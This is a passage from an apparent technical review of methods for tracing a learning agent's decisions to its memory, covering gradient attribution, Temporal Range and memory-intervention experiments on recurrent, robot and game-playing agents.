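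Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built from LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store, keep and output. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". These attributions are plausible, but nobody knew in advance how the network produced each word.

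### Vanishing gradients and saturated gates

Old observations in a recurrent memory pose a problem of their own, because their slope is a product with one factor for every step since:

∂F/∂o_k = ∂F/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} × … × ∂h_{k+1}/∂h_k × ∂h_k/∂o_k

Each factor that links one state to the next is a Jacobian, a table of the slopes relating each number in one state to each number in the next. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) showed that if every Jacobian shrinks changes to at most a fraction η of their size, the product shrinks them to at most η^(t−k). With η = 0.9, up to 39% of a change remains after nine steps, but less than 0.003% remains after 100. The product can also grow exponentially when the factors stay above 1, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

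A vanishing gradient may mean that the agent has forgotten the observation, but it can also mean that the memory is very stable. Pascanu and colleagues describe a recurrent state as settling towards one of several resting states, each surrounded by a region of states that lead to it. A small change within a region dies out, but a change large enough to cross into another region leads to a different resting state, and the difference persists.

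Suppose the remembered-cue agent stores its cue, +1 or −1, in a single number that it updates by the rule

h_t = tanh(3h_{t−1})

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The memory settles at about +0.995 or −0.995 and stays there indefinitely. Near either value, each step shrinks a small change to about 3% of its size. After nine steps the slope is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, although reversing the cue would reverse the memory and the turn.

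In theory, integrated gradients solves this problem. With a blank cue as the baseline, the exact integral attributes the memory's entire change of 0.995 to the cue. But nearly all of that change occurs very close to the baseline, where the slope reaches 3⁹, or 19,683. A sum over 300 evenly spaced points misses that region and gives less than 0.00001. Getting within 5% would take well over 100,000 evenly spaced points, or fewer points concentrated near the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and that check would reveal the error here.

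Gates cause similar trouble. An LSTM updates its stored content c_t like this:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × (new content)

The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t take values between 0 and 1. Along the direct route through c_t, the slope over many steps is the product of the forget gates, so a forget gate held at 0.99 preserves 37% of the slope over 100 steps. A gate can also saturate, meaning it is almost fully open or closed. The slope of a gate with value s is s(1 − s), which is only 0.001 at 0.999. If a cue decides whether a saturated gate admits a later observation, a small change in the cue barely moves the gate, even though reversing the cue might shut it.

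Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested plain gradients on LSTMs that classified simulated series of 100 steps. Each series was noise except for one block of informative values. When the block was between steps 30 and 70, the network was 98.6% accurate, yet the overlap between its gradients and the block was 0.000 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The overlap was also 0.000 when the block filled the first 30 steps, but that result is weaker evidence against gradients because the network was only 53.4% accurate and had hardly learned to use the block.

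Ismail and colleagues then gave the network direct access to all earlier inputs at each step, which raised accuracy to 100% and the overlap for the middle block to 0.124. Transformers also have direct access to earlier inputs, so vanishing gradients should be less of a problem for context memory. Applying this remedy to an agent that already has a recurrent memory would mean training a different agent.

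### What the baseline hides

The matching agent turns right when its two cues differ. If "left" is 0 and "right" is 1, its probability of turning right is

F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The slope for the first cue is 1 − 2x₂, and the slope for the second is 1 − 2x₁. If the baseline is two "left" cues, (0, 0), and the agent sees "right" and then "left", (1, 0), then x₁ rises from 0 to 1 along the path while x₂ stays at 0. The slope for the first cue is therefore always 1, and all of the attribution goes to that cue.

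The second cue gets no attribution because it equals its baseline value, which makes x_i − x′_i zero, even though flipping the cue would reverse the turn. The same happens to any input that matches its baseline, however the network uses it.

After two "right" cues, (1, 1), both inputs rise together and each slope is 1 − 2α. The slope falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so both cues score zero, although flipping either one would reverse the turn. A completeness check would not detect this problem, because the agent turns left both at the baseline and in the actual episode, so the scores should add up to zero. A policy that ignored the cues and always turned left would get the same scores.

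| Cues | Probability of turning right | Scores from a "left, left" baseline | Scores from a baseline halfway between the cues | Size of change if either cue flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Left, right | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 |

The halfway baseline, (0.5, 0.5), treats the cues equally and never gives either an attribution of zero. But it depends on how the network responds to a cue that is half "left" and half "right", which the agent has never seen. The formula above gives a sensible answer for such a cue, but a trained network might not.

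Another option is a baseline that differs from the real history in only one observation. By completeness, integrated gradients attributes the entire change in output to that observation. This change is the quantity on which the memory effect is based, and the investigator could also get it by running the network twice and subtracting the outputs. Integrated gradients adds information only when many inputs change together and the total must be divided among them.

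As with Shapley averages, equal attribution to two showings of a cue can't show whether the agent needed both or only one. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies, likewise objects that methods relying on individual gradients or perturbations do not describe how redundant or complementary inputs depend on one another. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs.

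### Why a low score can mislead

The matching agent's zeros are an instance of a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, as is SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values.

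Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any way a network might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising, falling or staying flat, some network has both. The score depends on the network's function all the way from the baseline to the input, so changing the function far from the input can produce any score without affecting the response nearby. A rule that uses only the score therefore can't reliably tell two such responses apart. In the worst case, its rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

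Training might rarely produce networks like this, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

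How far the theorem applies to memory depends on how the investigator uses the scores. It concerns small changes near the actual input, with the baseline further away. Replacing a "left" cue with "right" is a large change, and a baseline that makes exactly that replacement gives its exact effect. The theorem does apply when an investigator sets the whole history to zero as a baseline, finds a low score for an old camera image, and concludes that small changes to the image would not have mattered. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which for an agent's memory amounts to measuring the memory effect directly.

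*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. Scoring the matching agent's two cues as a group would remove the need to divide credit between them. The baseline would still matter, because changing both cues from "left" to "right" leaves them matching and the turn unchanged.

### Keeping parts of the history in place

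With an all-zero baseline, the path shrinks the entire history at once. Halfway along it, every camera image has half its brightness and every joint angle half its value. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies two problems with this for time series. First, the network may never have seen inputs like these, so its gradients there may mean little. Second, because all values shrink in proportion, the relations between earlier and later values stay the same, so the method never tests what happens when one part of a pattern is missing.

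The TIMING method keeps randomly chosen parts of the series at their real values and shrinks only the rest. An input's score is its value multiplied by its average slope across many random choices in which that input shrinks. TIMING chooses whole segments instead of isolated points so that the network still receives intact stretches of the series. To save time, it makes a new random choice at each point on the path instead of repeating the full calculation for every choice.

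For the matching agent, this fixes some of the zero scores. Suppose each cue has an even chance of keeping its real value. After "right, right", the first cue's average slope is still 0 when the second cue shrinks with it, but −1 when the second cue stays at "right". The average is −0.5, so the first cue no longer gets a zero, and neither does the second. The two scores now add up to −1, although the output is the same at the baseline and the actual input, a loss of completeness that Jang and colleagues accept. After "right, left", the second cue still gets zero because it equals its baseline.

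Jang and colleagues' main test used MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, and a recurrent network that predicted whether patients would die. Nobody knows which measurements such a network uses, so they replaced the 50 highest-scoring measurements with zeros, one after another, and added up the size of every change in the prediction. They call this total the cumulative prediction difference. Replacing all 50 at once would let opposite effects on the prediction cancel out.

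TIMING scored 0.366, against 0.342 for integrated gradients with measurements ranked by absolute score. Three recent methods designed for time series scored 0.204 (Extrmask), 0.027 (TimeX++) and 0.013 (ContraLSP), so most of TIMING's advantage over them comes from integrated gradients itself. The gain from keeping segments is about the size of the standard error, 0.021, and nearly disappears when averages rather than zeros replace the removed measurements (0.177 against 0.172). Zeros may favour methods that use a zero baseline, because the test then makes the same replacement as the method. The gain was far larger on data from industrial boilers, where TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients 0.752.

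TIMING did not score highest on simulated data, where the informative inputs are known. On one such dataset it scored 0.926 for precision, a measure of how many of the inputs it picked were informative, and 0.434 for recall, a measure of how many of the informative inputs it found. Extrmask scored 0.978 for precision, and ContraLSP scored 0.851 for recall. Jang and colleagues point out that a network may not use the informative inputs, so these scores are imperfect too.

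All of these tests used classifiers, which receive a finished series and label it. Keeping segments makes inputs more familiar, but an agent's history also contains the results of its own actions, so a retained segment can contradict the parts that shrink, leaving a history that could not have happened. For example, if the cue fades towards a blank while the walk along the left wall stays in place, the agent appears to have gone left for no reason.

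### Tests on simulated series and trained agents

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison that included integrated gradients. They built 70 simulated datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps, and reported results for networks that were more than 95% accurate. To test each method, they replaced the inputs it ranked highest with new samples from the original noise, so that the series stayed similar to the original data, and measured how much accuracy fell.

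The methods often found the right time step but gave high scores to almost every feature in it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which old observation mattered. More seriously, with LSTMs, removing the highest-ranked inputs hurt accuracy about as much as removing inputs in random order. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did.

Ismail and colleagues improved the scores substantially by combining gradients with a simple ablation. They masked one time step at a time and measured how much all the other scores changed, then did the same for each feature within the important steps.

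Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten Atari-style games, each with a version that shows the full state and a version that hides part of it. They then took the gradient of each trained agent's value estimates (its predictions of future reward for each action) with respect to every earlier screen, and expressed each screen's gradient as a share of the total.

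Screens from the first two-thirds of the episode received a substantial share of the attribution in every game and with every kind of memory, even though the current screen showed everything relevant. To test whether the agents really responded to these earlier screens, Wang and colleagues added noise to one of them or shuffled the first few. Both changes altered the agents' value estimates and preferred actions, sometimes much later in the episode. The gradients therefore reflected a real sensitivity to earlier screens.

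Shares can exaggerate this sensitivity because they always add up to 1, even when every gradient is tiny. An old screen can also raise the value estimates of all actions equally, which changes no decision. Wang and colleagues also define a version for action probabilities, which avoids this problem. The noisy and shuffled histories are unlike those the agents met in training, so the results are better evidence of how easily old observations can disturb an agent than of how much they shaped its normal choices.

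### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, summarise how far back an agent looks in a single number. They take a window of T steps and compute the Jacobian of the agent's output at each step s with respect to its observation at each earlier step t. The weight of an observation is the average size of its Jacobians over all later outputs:

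w_t = [1 / (T − t)] × Σ_{s>t} ‖∂y_s/∂o_t‖

Here y_s is the agent's output at step s, and ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a table of slopes. Temporal Range is the average lag, with each lag weighted by w_t:

Range = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

The weights show how much each earlier observation influenced the decision, which is more informative than the average lag alone. If an agent relied equally on observations from 1 and 19 steps earlier, the average lag would be 10, even though the observation from 10 steps earlier had no effect.

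Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the measure on Copy-k, a task in which the agent must output what it observed exactly k steps earlier. They report that the range increases with k, stays small in tasks that don't require memory, and matches the shortest history an agent needs. Their tables support the first claim only loosely and conflict with the other two. On Copy-1, where the true lag is 1, the four types of network they trained had ranges from 8.4 to 12.3. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the agent needs little more than the current observation, the ranges were from 1.9 to 12.4.

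The formula can account for most of the gap on Copy-1 because it averages over outputs throughout the window but measures every lag from the window's end. In a 32-step window, an observation at step 10 of Copy-1 affects only the output at step 11, yet the formula gives a lag of 22. The paper's appendix proves that the range on Copy-k is exactly k, but the proof assumes that only the final output depends on any observation, whereas the experiments used every output.

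For an agent that copies perfectly, an observation's only nonzero Jacobian is the one k steps later, so its weight is proportional to 1 / (T − t). With the experiments' window of 32 steps, the range becomes:

(32 − k) / (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/31)

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do not make this calculation. The table compares its results with their measurements.

| Task | True lag | Calculated range for perfect copying | Measured range across four types of network |
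|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 1 | 7.7 | 8.4–12.3 |
| Copy-3 | 3 | 11.5 | 7.9–17.3 |
| Copy-5 | 5 | 13.9 | 10.5–17.3 |
| Copy-10 | 10 | 18.4 | 12.2–16.7 |

The network with a range of 8.4 on Copy-1 was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. It performed the task almost perfectly, and its range is close to the calculated 7.7. The paper also reports a variant that uses each observation's largest Jacobian instead of the average. For perfect copying on Copy-1, this variant should give 16.0, and the measured values were between 15.5 and 16.0. The measured and calculated values differ more on the harder tasks, where many of the agents performed poorly and their gradients probably spread over other lags.

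Measuring each lag from the output it affects, as s − t, would give exactly k for perfect copying. Using only the final output would also give exactly k, and it is the natural choice for explaining one decision.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the ranges against behaviour by rebuilding each agent's recurrent state at every step from only the last m observations. The GRU scored best on Copy-1 with m = 2, which covers the current observation and the one before. This matches the true lag of 1 rather than the measured range of 8.4. On CartPole, the GRU did best with the current observation alone.

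They also used the range to choose a window for larger networks. On Copy-10, the measured range of 16.6 led to a window of 18 observations, and the network scored 0.979 out of 1. With half that window, it scored 0.052. The task needs 11 observations, the current one and the ten before it, so any window at least that long contains the answer. The result supports using the range as a generous upper limit on how much history to keep, but it does not show that the range measures how far back the agent looks.

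If an investigator can't differentiate an agent's policy, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest training a small substitute network on the same task and measuring that network instead. But in their CartPole results, networks that all performed well had very different ranges, so a substitute's range may reflect the task and the substitute's own design more than the original agent.

### Confounding and nonstationarity

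Gradient methods avoid the most direct harm from confounding. The agent in the building with two wings ignores an early sign and follows a late one. If the log omits the late sign, the early one gets false credit in an analysis of the log. The network's gradient with respect to the early sign, however, is zero at every point on every path, so the sign's integrated gradient is also zero. This holds even if the two signs always agree, in which case a log can't separate their effects.

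The method needs the inputs the network actually received. If the log omits the late sign, the investigator has to guess the missing input to rerun the network. If the guess is wrong, the attributions will be for a history the agent never saw.

Correlations from training can still affect the scores indirectly. If the two signs always agreed during training, nothing trained the network to respond sensibly when they differ. Blanking one sign, or fading the two at different rates, creates histories in which they do differ, so the scores can reflect the network's responses to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Using a real episode from the other wing as the baseline makes both ends of the path realistic, but the points in between still contain blended signs that no agent would see.

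Changes in an agent's behavior over time affect integrated gradients less than tests that pool many episodes, because each attribution concerns one decision by one set of weights. The agent in the earlier example reverses its response to the cue halfway through the record, which makes the pooled transfer entropy zero. With a blank baseline and "turn left" as the action, a "left" cue scores about +0.5 in the first half and about −0.5 in the second, and both scores are correct. Averaging them would give about zero, so an investigator who wants a summary should average their absolute values or keep the halves separate.

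If developers update an agent while it is running, the investigator needs the weights the agent used to make the decision, because later weights may produce the same action for a different reason. Even with the same weights, an attribution for one decision doesn't apply to others, because an agent may use its memory for one decision and not for the next.

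## Experiments that erase, freeze or swap an agent's memory

An experiment makes a definite change to the agent's memory or history, runs the network again and compares the actions, whereas integrated gradients adds up the network's responses to inputs partly blended with a baseline. Measuring the memory effect takes one experiment for each past observation. Changing the whole memory at once takes fewer runs, but the results are less specific.

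### Five interventions and what each one tests

A recurrent agent computes its hidden state from its previous hidden state and its current observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), so an investigator can alter h_{t−1} just before a decision and still let the agent see o_t.

Blanking sets h_{t−1} to zeros, or to its value at the start of an episode. If the action probabilities change, the decision depends on the memory, but the result doesn't show which observation mattered. After blanking, the remembered-cue agent has no cue to follow, so it turns at random at the junction.

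Freezing keeps the state h_k from an earlier step k, computes each later action from f(h_k, o_t), and then discards the update. This tests whether the agent needs to remember anything it observed after step k. Freezing the remembered-cue agent after step 1 doesn't affect its turn, because it has already stored the cue.

Rebuilding clears the state and runs the network on only the last m observations, which tests whether anything older affects the decision. In the corridor, the cue is the tenth most recent observation, so the agent turns correctly only when m is at least 10. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used such truncated histories to check Temporal Range.

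Replacing one past observation and replaying the rest measures the memory effect. Of the five interventions, only this one tests a particular observation.

Transplanting copies h_{t−1} from another episode. The agent still has a memory, but of different events, so this tests whether the memory's content determines the action. The remembered-cue agent turns right when given the state from an episode that began with "right". Researchers call this activation patching, especially when they copy only part of a network's internal state, such as one layer at one time step. Each part needs its own run, so researchers often screen the parts with a faster approximation, then test the most promising ones exactly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

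### Interventions on a robot's memory

In November 2026, Park and colleagues reported three of these interventions on MemJev, the robot system that solves the shell game. MemJev chooses the robot's next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a separate policy without memory moves the arm. MemJev's window holds the last eight camera frames, which cover 6.4 seconds, and it relies on its recurrent state for anything older.

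The tests used 800 simulated episodes, 50 for each of 16 tasks, and left the network's weights unchanged. In the first condition, Park and colleagues cleared the state before every decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames. In the second, they froze the state once the robot began to act, so it contained only the demonstration video that precedes some tasks. In the third, they replaced the state before each decision with one from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task. In the fourth, they kept the demonstration out of the state. The table gives the percentage of episodes that succeeded.

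| Condition | All tasks | Counting repeated actions | Tracking hidden objects | Recalling earlier events | Imitating a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Rebuilt from eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen after the demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Swapped with another episode | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
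| Demonstration left out | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |

The first row averages three runs and each of the others comes from a single run, but the differences between rows are much too large for this to matter. In a matched comparison, 259 episodes succeeded only with the unchanged state, and 18 succeeded only with the rebuilt state.

Freezing the robot's memory state, which stops it from recording its own actions, makes performance collapse on the counting tasks but barely changes it on the imitation tasks. Leaving out the demonstration makes imitation performance collapse and doesn't affect counting, because the counting tasks have no demonstration. The two interventions show which part of the history each group of tasks relies on, but neither identifies a particular frame.

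Park and colleagues also followed the accuracy of MemJev's subgoal choices over time in nine tasks that begin with a video. MemJev was roughly as accurate with the frozen memory as with the normal one for about 12 seconds after the video ended, and less accurate after that. Between 51 and 65 seconds, it chose the correct subgoal in 70.6% of decisions with its normal memory, 50.6% with the frozen one and 30.6% with the rebuilt one. The later choices therefore depend partly on what MemJev recorded while the robot was acting. Some of the gap may come from earlier mistakes, since a wrong subgoal changes what the robot sees next.

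Park and colleagues also trained a new model that had no recurrent memory and saw only the last eight frames. It succeeded in 38.2% of episodes, compared with 57.3% for the model trained with memory.

Retraining tests how well a model can learn to do the tasks without memory, while the interventions test how much the existing model relies on its memory. The retrained model and the model with the rebuilt state both had only eight frames, but the retrained model did better, at 38.2% against 26.8%. Most of the difference was in counting, where the retrained model succeeded in 41.5% of episodes and the model with the rebuilt state in 16.0%. The retrained model had presumably learned to use recent frames more fully, which was less necessary for the original model.

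An agent could therefore depend heavily on its memory even if another agent could do the same task without any. For example, a memoryless agent can match the remembered-cue agent's success by staying close to the wall, but the remembered-cue agent may still be using its memory.

### Transplants between episodes

A lower success rate shows that an intervention disrupted the agent. A transplant can provide more specific evidence if the agent starts to act on the donor episode's history. Zhang and colleagues, who built pairs of histories for a task in which a robot returns a block to its tray, also swapped memories during ordinary episodes. They tested two robot policies 48 times each. When they gave the robot a history in which the block belonged in a different place, the robot went to the donor's target in all 48 trials with each policy and never completed its own task. When they used the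 same procedure to put back the robot's own history, one policy succeeded 48 times and the other 47, so replacing the memory did little harm in itself.

After transplants early in the task, the robot's next few movements favoured neither target, but in every run it later went to the target in its transplanted history. An investigator who compared only the next few movements would have missed this effect.

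Zhang and colleagues also erased a memory and then restored part of it. One policy stores 30 recent observations and a separate 4,096-byte entry called the anchor. In a block-swapping task, it succeeded in 26 of 36 episodes normally and in 6 after the erasure. Restoring only the anchor raised this to 20, the same as restoring everything. By then the policy had already refilled its store of recent observations, so only the anchor still differed.

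Li and colleagues transplanted memories between episodes in a maze. Their agent sees only the squares around it and keeps its recurrent state when it returns to the start. It typically needs about 250 steps to search a new maze and settle on a route. With a state copied from a run that had already settled, it needed about 50. They then identified the directions in the state that correlated most strongly with the agent's routes. The advantage remained when they randomized everything except those directions, and disappeared when they randomized only those directions. The agent therefore used the information in those directions, which a probe could not have shown.

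A transplant can also show that an agent makes little use of the history it receives. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied robot policies that receive recent camera frames. In the smallest policy, which receives two frames, a probe could recover much of the earlier frame's content, but almost all of that content was also in the current frame. They replaced the network's internal values for the earlier frame with values from another episode and measured how far the action moved. Because this policy's actions are partly random, even replacing the values with identical ones moved the action by about 0.15 on their scale, so they subtracted that amount from every result.

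The policy relied significantly more on the earlier frame only when the current frame was completely blacked out. Blurring the current frame or covering part of it had no significant effect. Blocking the network's access to the earlier frame, instead of replacing its contents, produced the same pattern. Another policy with a different design relied on its history less during a blackout than before it, so the result doesn't extend to all robot policies. The recordings came from tasks in which the current image nearly always determines the right action, so the policies had little need for past information.

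### Earlier attempts to read a memory's structure

Some researchers have tried to describe what a memory contains before altering it. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displayed the 128 numbers in a game-playing agent's recurrent state as a heat map over time. Three experts found numbers that seemed to work as flags. One expert thought a number recorded whether the agent had seen green armour, but revised that interpretation after watching other episodes. Jaunet and colleagues treated such interpretations as hypotheses to test by other means.

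Also in 2019, Koul and colleagues introduced a way to turn a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine, which is a list of states, each with an action, and rules for moving between them. They trained small networks to compress each memory state and each observation into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s. They inserted these networks into the policy, ran it and recorded which codes followed which. A standard algorithm then merged equivalent states. The resulting machine for the Atari game Pong needed no memory, and the one for Bowling did not use its observations.

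Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states hid how the policies made decisions, so they worked with the larger, unmerged machines. They looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove all but one branch at every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. A machine with no decision points plays a fixed sequence of actions, so the agent needs to remember only its place in that sequence.

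In the control tasks, a machine for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points, and one for balancing a pole kept two of six.

The two results for Pong, one machine that needs no memory and another that needs no observations, are compatible because the games were deterministic. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, every game unfolds identically, so the screen and the step count can each be inferred from the other. Either is enough to choose the action, so a machine that works with only one of them doesn't show which one the original network used.

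*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, posted in 2023, applied activation patching to MemoryDT, a small transformer. MemoryDT plays Minigrid-Memory, the object-matching task, in which it must remember whether it saw a key or a ball. Its context memory covers nine time steps.

In one test, the author told the model to aim for a low reward, which makes it choose the wrong object. With a key in the history, the network was almost undecided at the junction, with a difference of −0.07 between its raw scores for the two turns. Changing the key to a ball moved the difference to −8.28, a strong preference for turning right. To find where the information travelled, the author copied internal values between the two runs and calculated

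restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the difference in scores in one run. A value of 1 means that the copied part restores the whole difference. The information moved directly from the time step that showed the object to the one where the agent chose its turn.

In one of the four layouts, the agent sometimes turned around to look at the first object again before choosing. An agent that does this may not need the original observation, even though the task appears to require memory.

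### Plans stored by Sokoban agents

Two studies from 2025 read and altered the memories of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Both used a recurrent network that updates its state three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes' outputs formed connected routes across the board that looked like plans.

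To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the state to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added a direction that pointed along the long route. When they altered the plan for the agent's own route, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the network layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of a similar size. When they altered the plan for a box's route, the change succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

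Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and they identified 59 that represent future paths. Erasing what those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, and erasing those lowered the rate by 41.3%.

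These experiments show that the agents use their memories, but not that they rely on facts they can no longer see. The whole Sokoban board is visible at every step, so an agent could in principle work out its plan again. Its memory saves it from repeating the calculation. Erasing that memory can therefore lower the agent's performance even when the current observation contains all the information it needs.

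### States the network never meets

Altering an agent's memory may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a version of the wall-hugging agent has a recurrent state that always settles at 1, whatever the agent saw, and its calculations rely on that constant. Setting the state to 0 could change which way the agent turns, even though the state holds no information about the past. Swapping in the state from any other episode would replace 1 with 1 and correctly show no effect.

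Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this problem by erasing only what a channel carried over, then letting the network recompute the channel from the observation and the other channels. This kept the channel's values closer to those that occurred in training. Park and colleagues' rebuilt state is also computed from real frames, but it resembles the state of an episode that began eight frames ago. The model might therefore have acted as if the task had just started, which would be especially harmful in counting.

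Random changes can measure how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaced a state transplanted in a language model experiment with a random one of the same length. The success rate was still 20.7%, so disturbance accounted for about a fifth of the effect.

Drawing replacements from real episodes is a better remedy, but a realistic memory can still conflict with the agent's current situation, as when an agent at the left wall receives a memory of "right". Zhang and colleagues built paired histories that avoid such conflicts. In 48 further pairs, they also checked that differences that should not matter, such as which detour the robot had taken, did not affect its choice. Such pairs take work to construct, and for the block-swapping task Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce their pairs exactly in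 ordinary episodes.

An agent's memory state can also recover from a change before the change affects a decision. When Li and colleagues disturbed a trained agent's memory, it soon returned to its usual pattern. An intervention many steps before a decision may therefore have no effect on it, even if the agent uses the part of its memory that was changed.

### Redundant copies and joint effects

Changing one observation at a time can miss a dependence that appears only when several change together. The table gives the probability that corridor agents turn left before and after such changes.

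| Agent, cues and change | Unchanged | First cue changed | Second cue changed | Both changed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cue, "left" twice, blanked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Repeated cue, "left" twice, reversed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching cues, "left" and "left", reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Left only if both say "left", after "right" twice, reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

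The last column is

interaction = P(both changed) − P(first changed) − P(second changed) + P(unchanged)

It is zero when the effect of changing both cues is the sum of the separate effects. In the first and last rows, neither cue seems to matter alone, but changing both alters the turn. For the matching agent, changing either cue alone alters the turn, but reversing both has no effect, so an investigator who replaced the whole history could wrongly conclude that the agent has no memory. Testing only single changes or only joint changes can therefore miss the effect of memory.

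The same problem occurs inside a network. If an agent stores its cue in two places and can act on either copy, erasing one doesn't change its decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists redundant circuits as a main risk of activation patching, along with unfamiliar states and correlated variables that the investigator accidentally changes together.

The number of runs grows quickly when observations are replaced jointly. With one replacement for each observation, a history of 1,000 observations takes 1,000 runs to test singly, 499,500 to test in every pair, and 2^1000 to test in every combination. Each test also needs several replacements, because a random donor episode may contain the same relevant information as the original. If the cue is equally likely to be left or right, ten donors will almost certainly include one with a different cue. If only 1% of episodes contain a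 different cue, about 300 donors are needed for a 95% chance of including one. Testing every pair with 20 donors each would take about 10 million runs.

If the agent relies on just one observation, the investigator can find it with fewer tests by repeatedly halving the history. The investigator replaces one half, checks whether the decision changes, and then divides the half that must contain the observation. This finds one observation among 1,000 in about ten rounds. But if the agent has two redundant copies in different halves, replacing either half leaves the decision unchanged, and the search goes wrong at the first step.

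### Confounding and changing policies

Replacing an observation with a randomly chosen one breaks the link between the observation and its usual causes. In the building with two wings, setting the early sign by coin toss makes it independent of the wing. In a replay, the late sign also stays as recorded, so any change in the action must come from the network's response to the early sign. This holds even if the investigator doesn't know the wings exist, as long as the replay includes every input the agent received.

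A changing policy can still hide a cue's effect when the investigator chooses every cue at random. The agent that reverses its response to the cue halfway through the record shows an average effect of zero. As with integrated gradients, the investigator needs the weights the agent used for each decision and should average the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs. The result describes the versions of the agent tested and may not apply to later ones.

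If the agent is still learning, the experiment can also change it. An investigator can prevent this by experimenting on a copy with frozen weights. The copy must also include the recurrent state, because an agent like the one in Li and colleagues' maze adapts through its memory alone.

Tracking a policy through training requires repeating the tests on saved versions. Bush and colleagues saved their Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. They found that the probes decoded its plans more accurately from around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to think. An intervention that takes 1,000 runs on one version would take 50,000 across all 50.

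## Tracing the actions of language-model agents to their context and stored memories

A language-model agent keeps most of its memory as text. Its context contains the user's requests, tool results and its own reasoning, and many agents also keep notes in a stored memory. Unlike a recurrent state, text lets an investigator delete or rewrite any one passage and run the model again. This test can miss a passage's influence, because the agent often restates important information in its reasoning, a summary or a note, and its later decisions may depend on the copy.

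### When notes relay an observation

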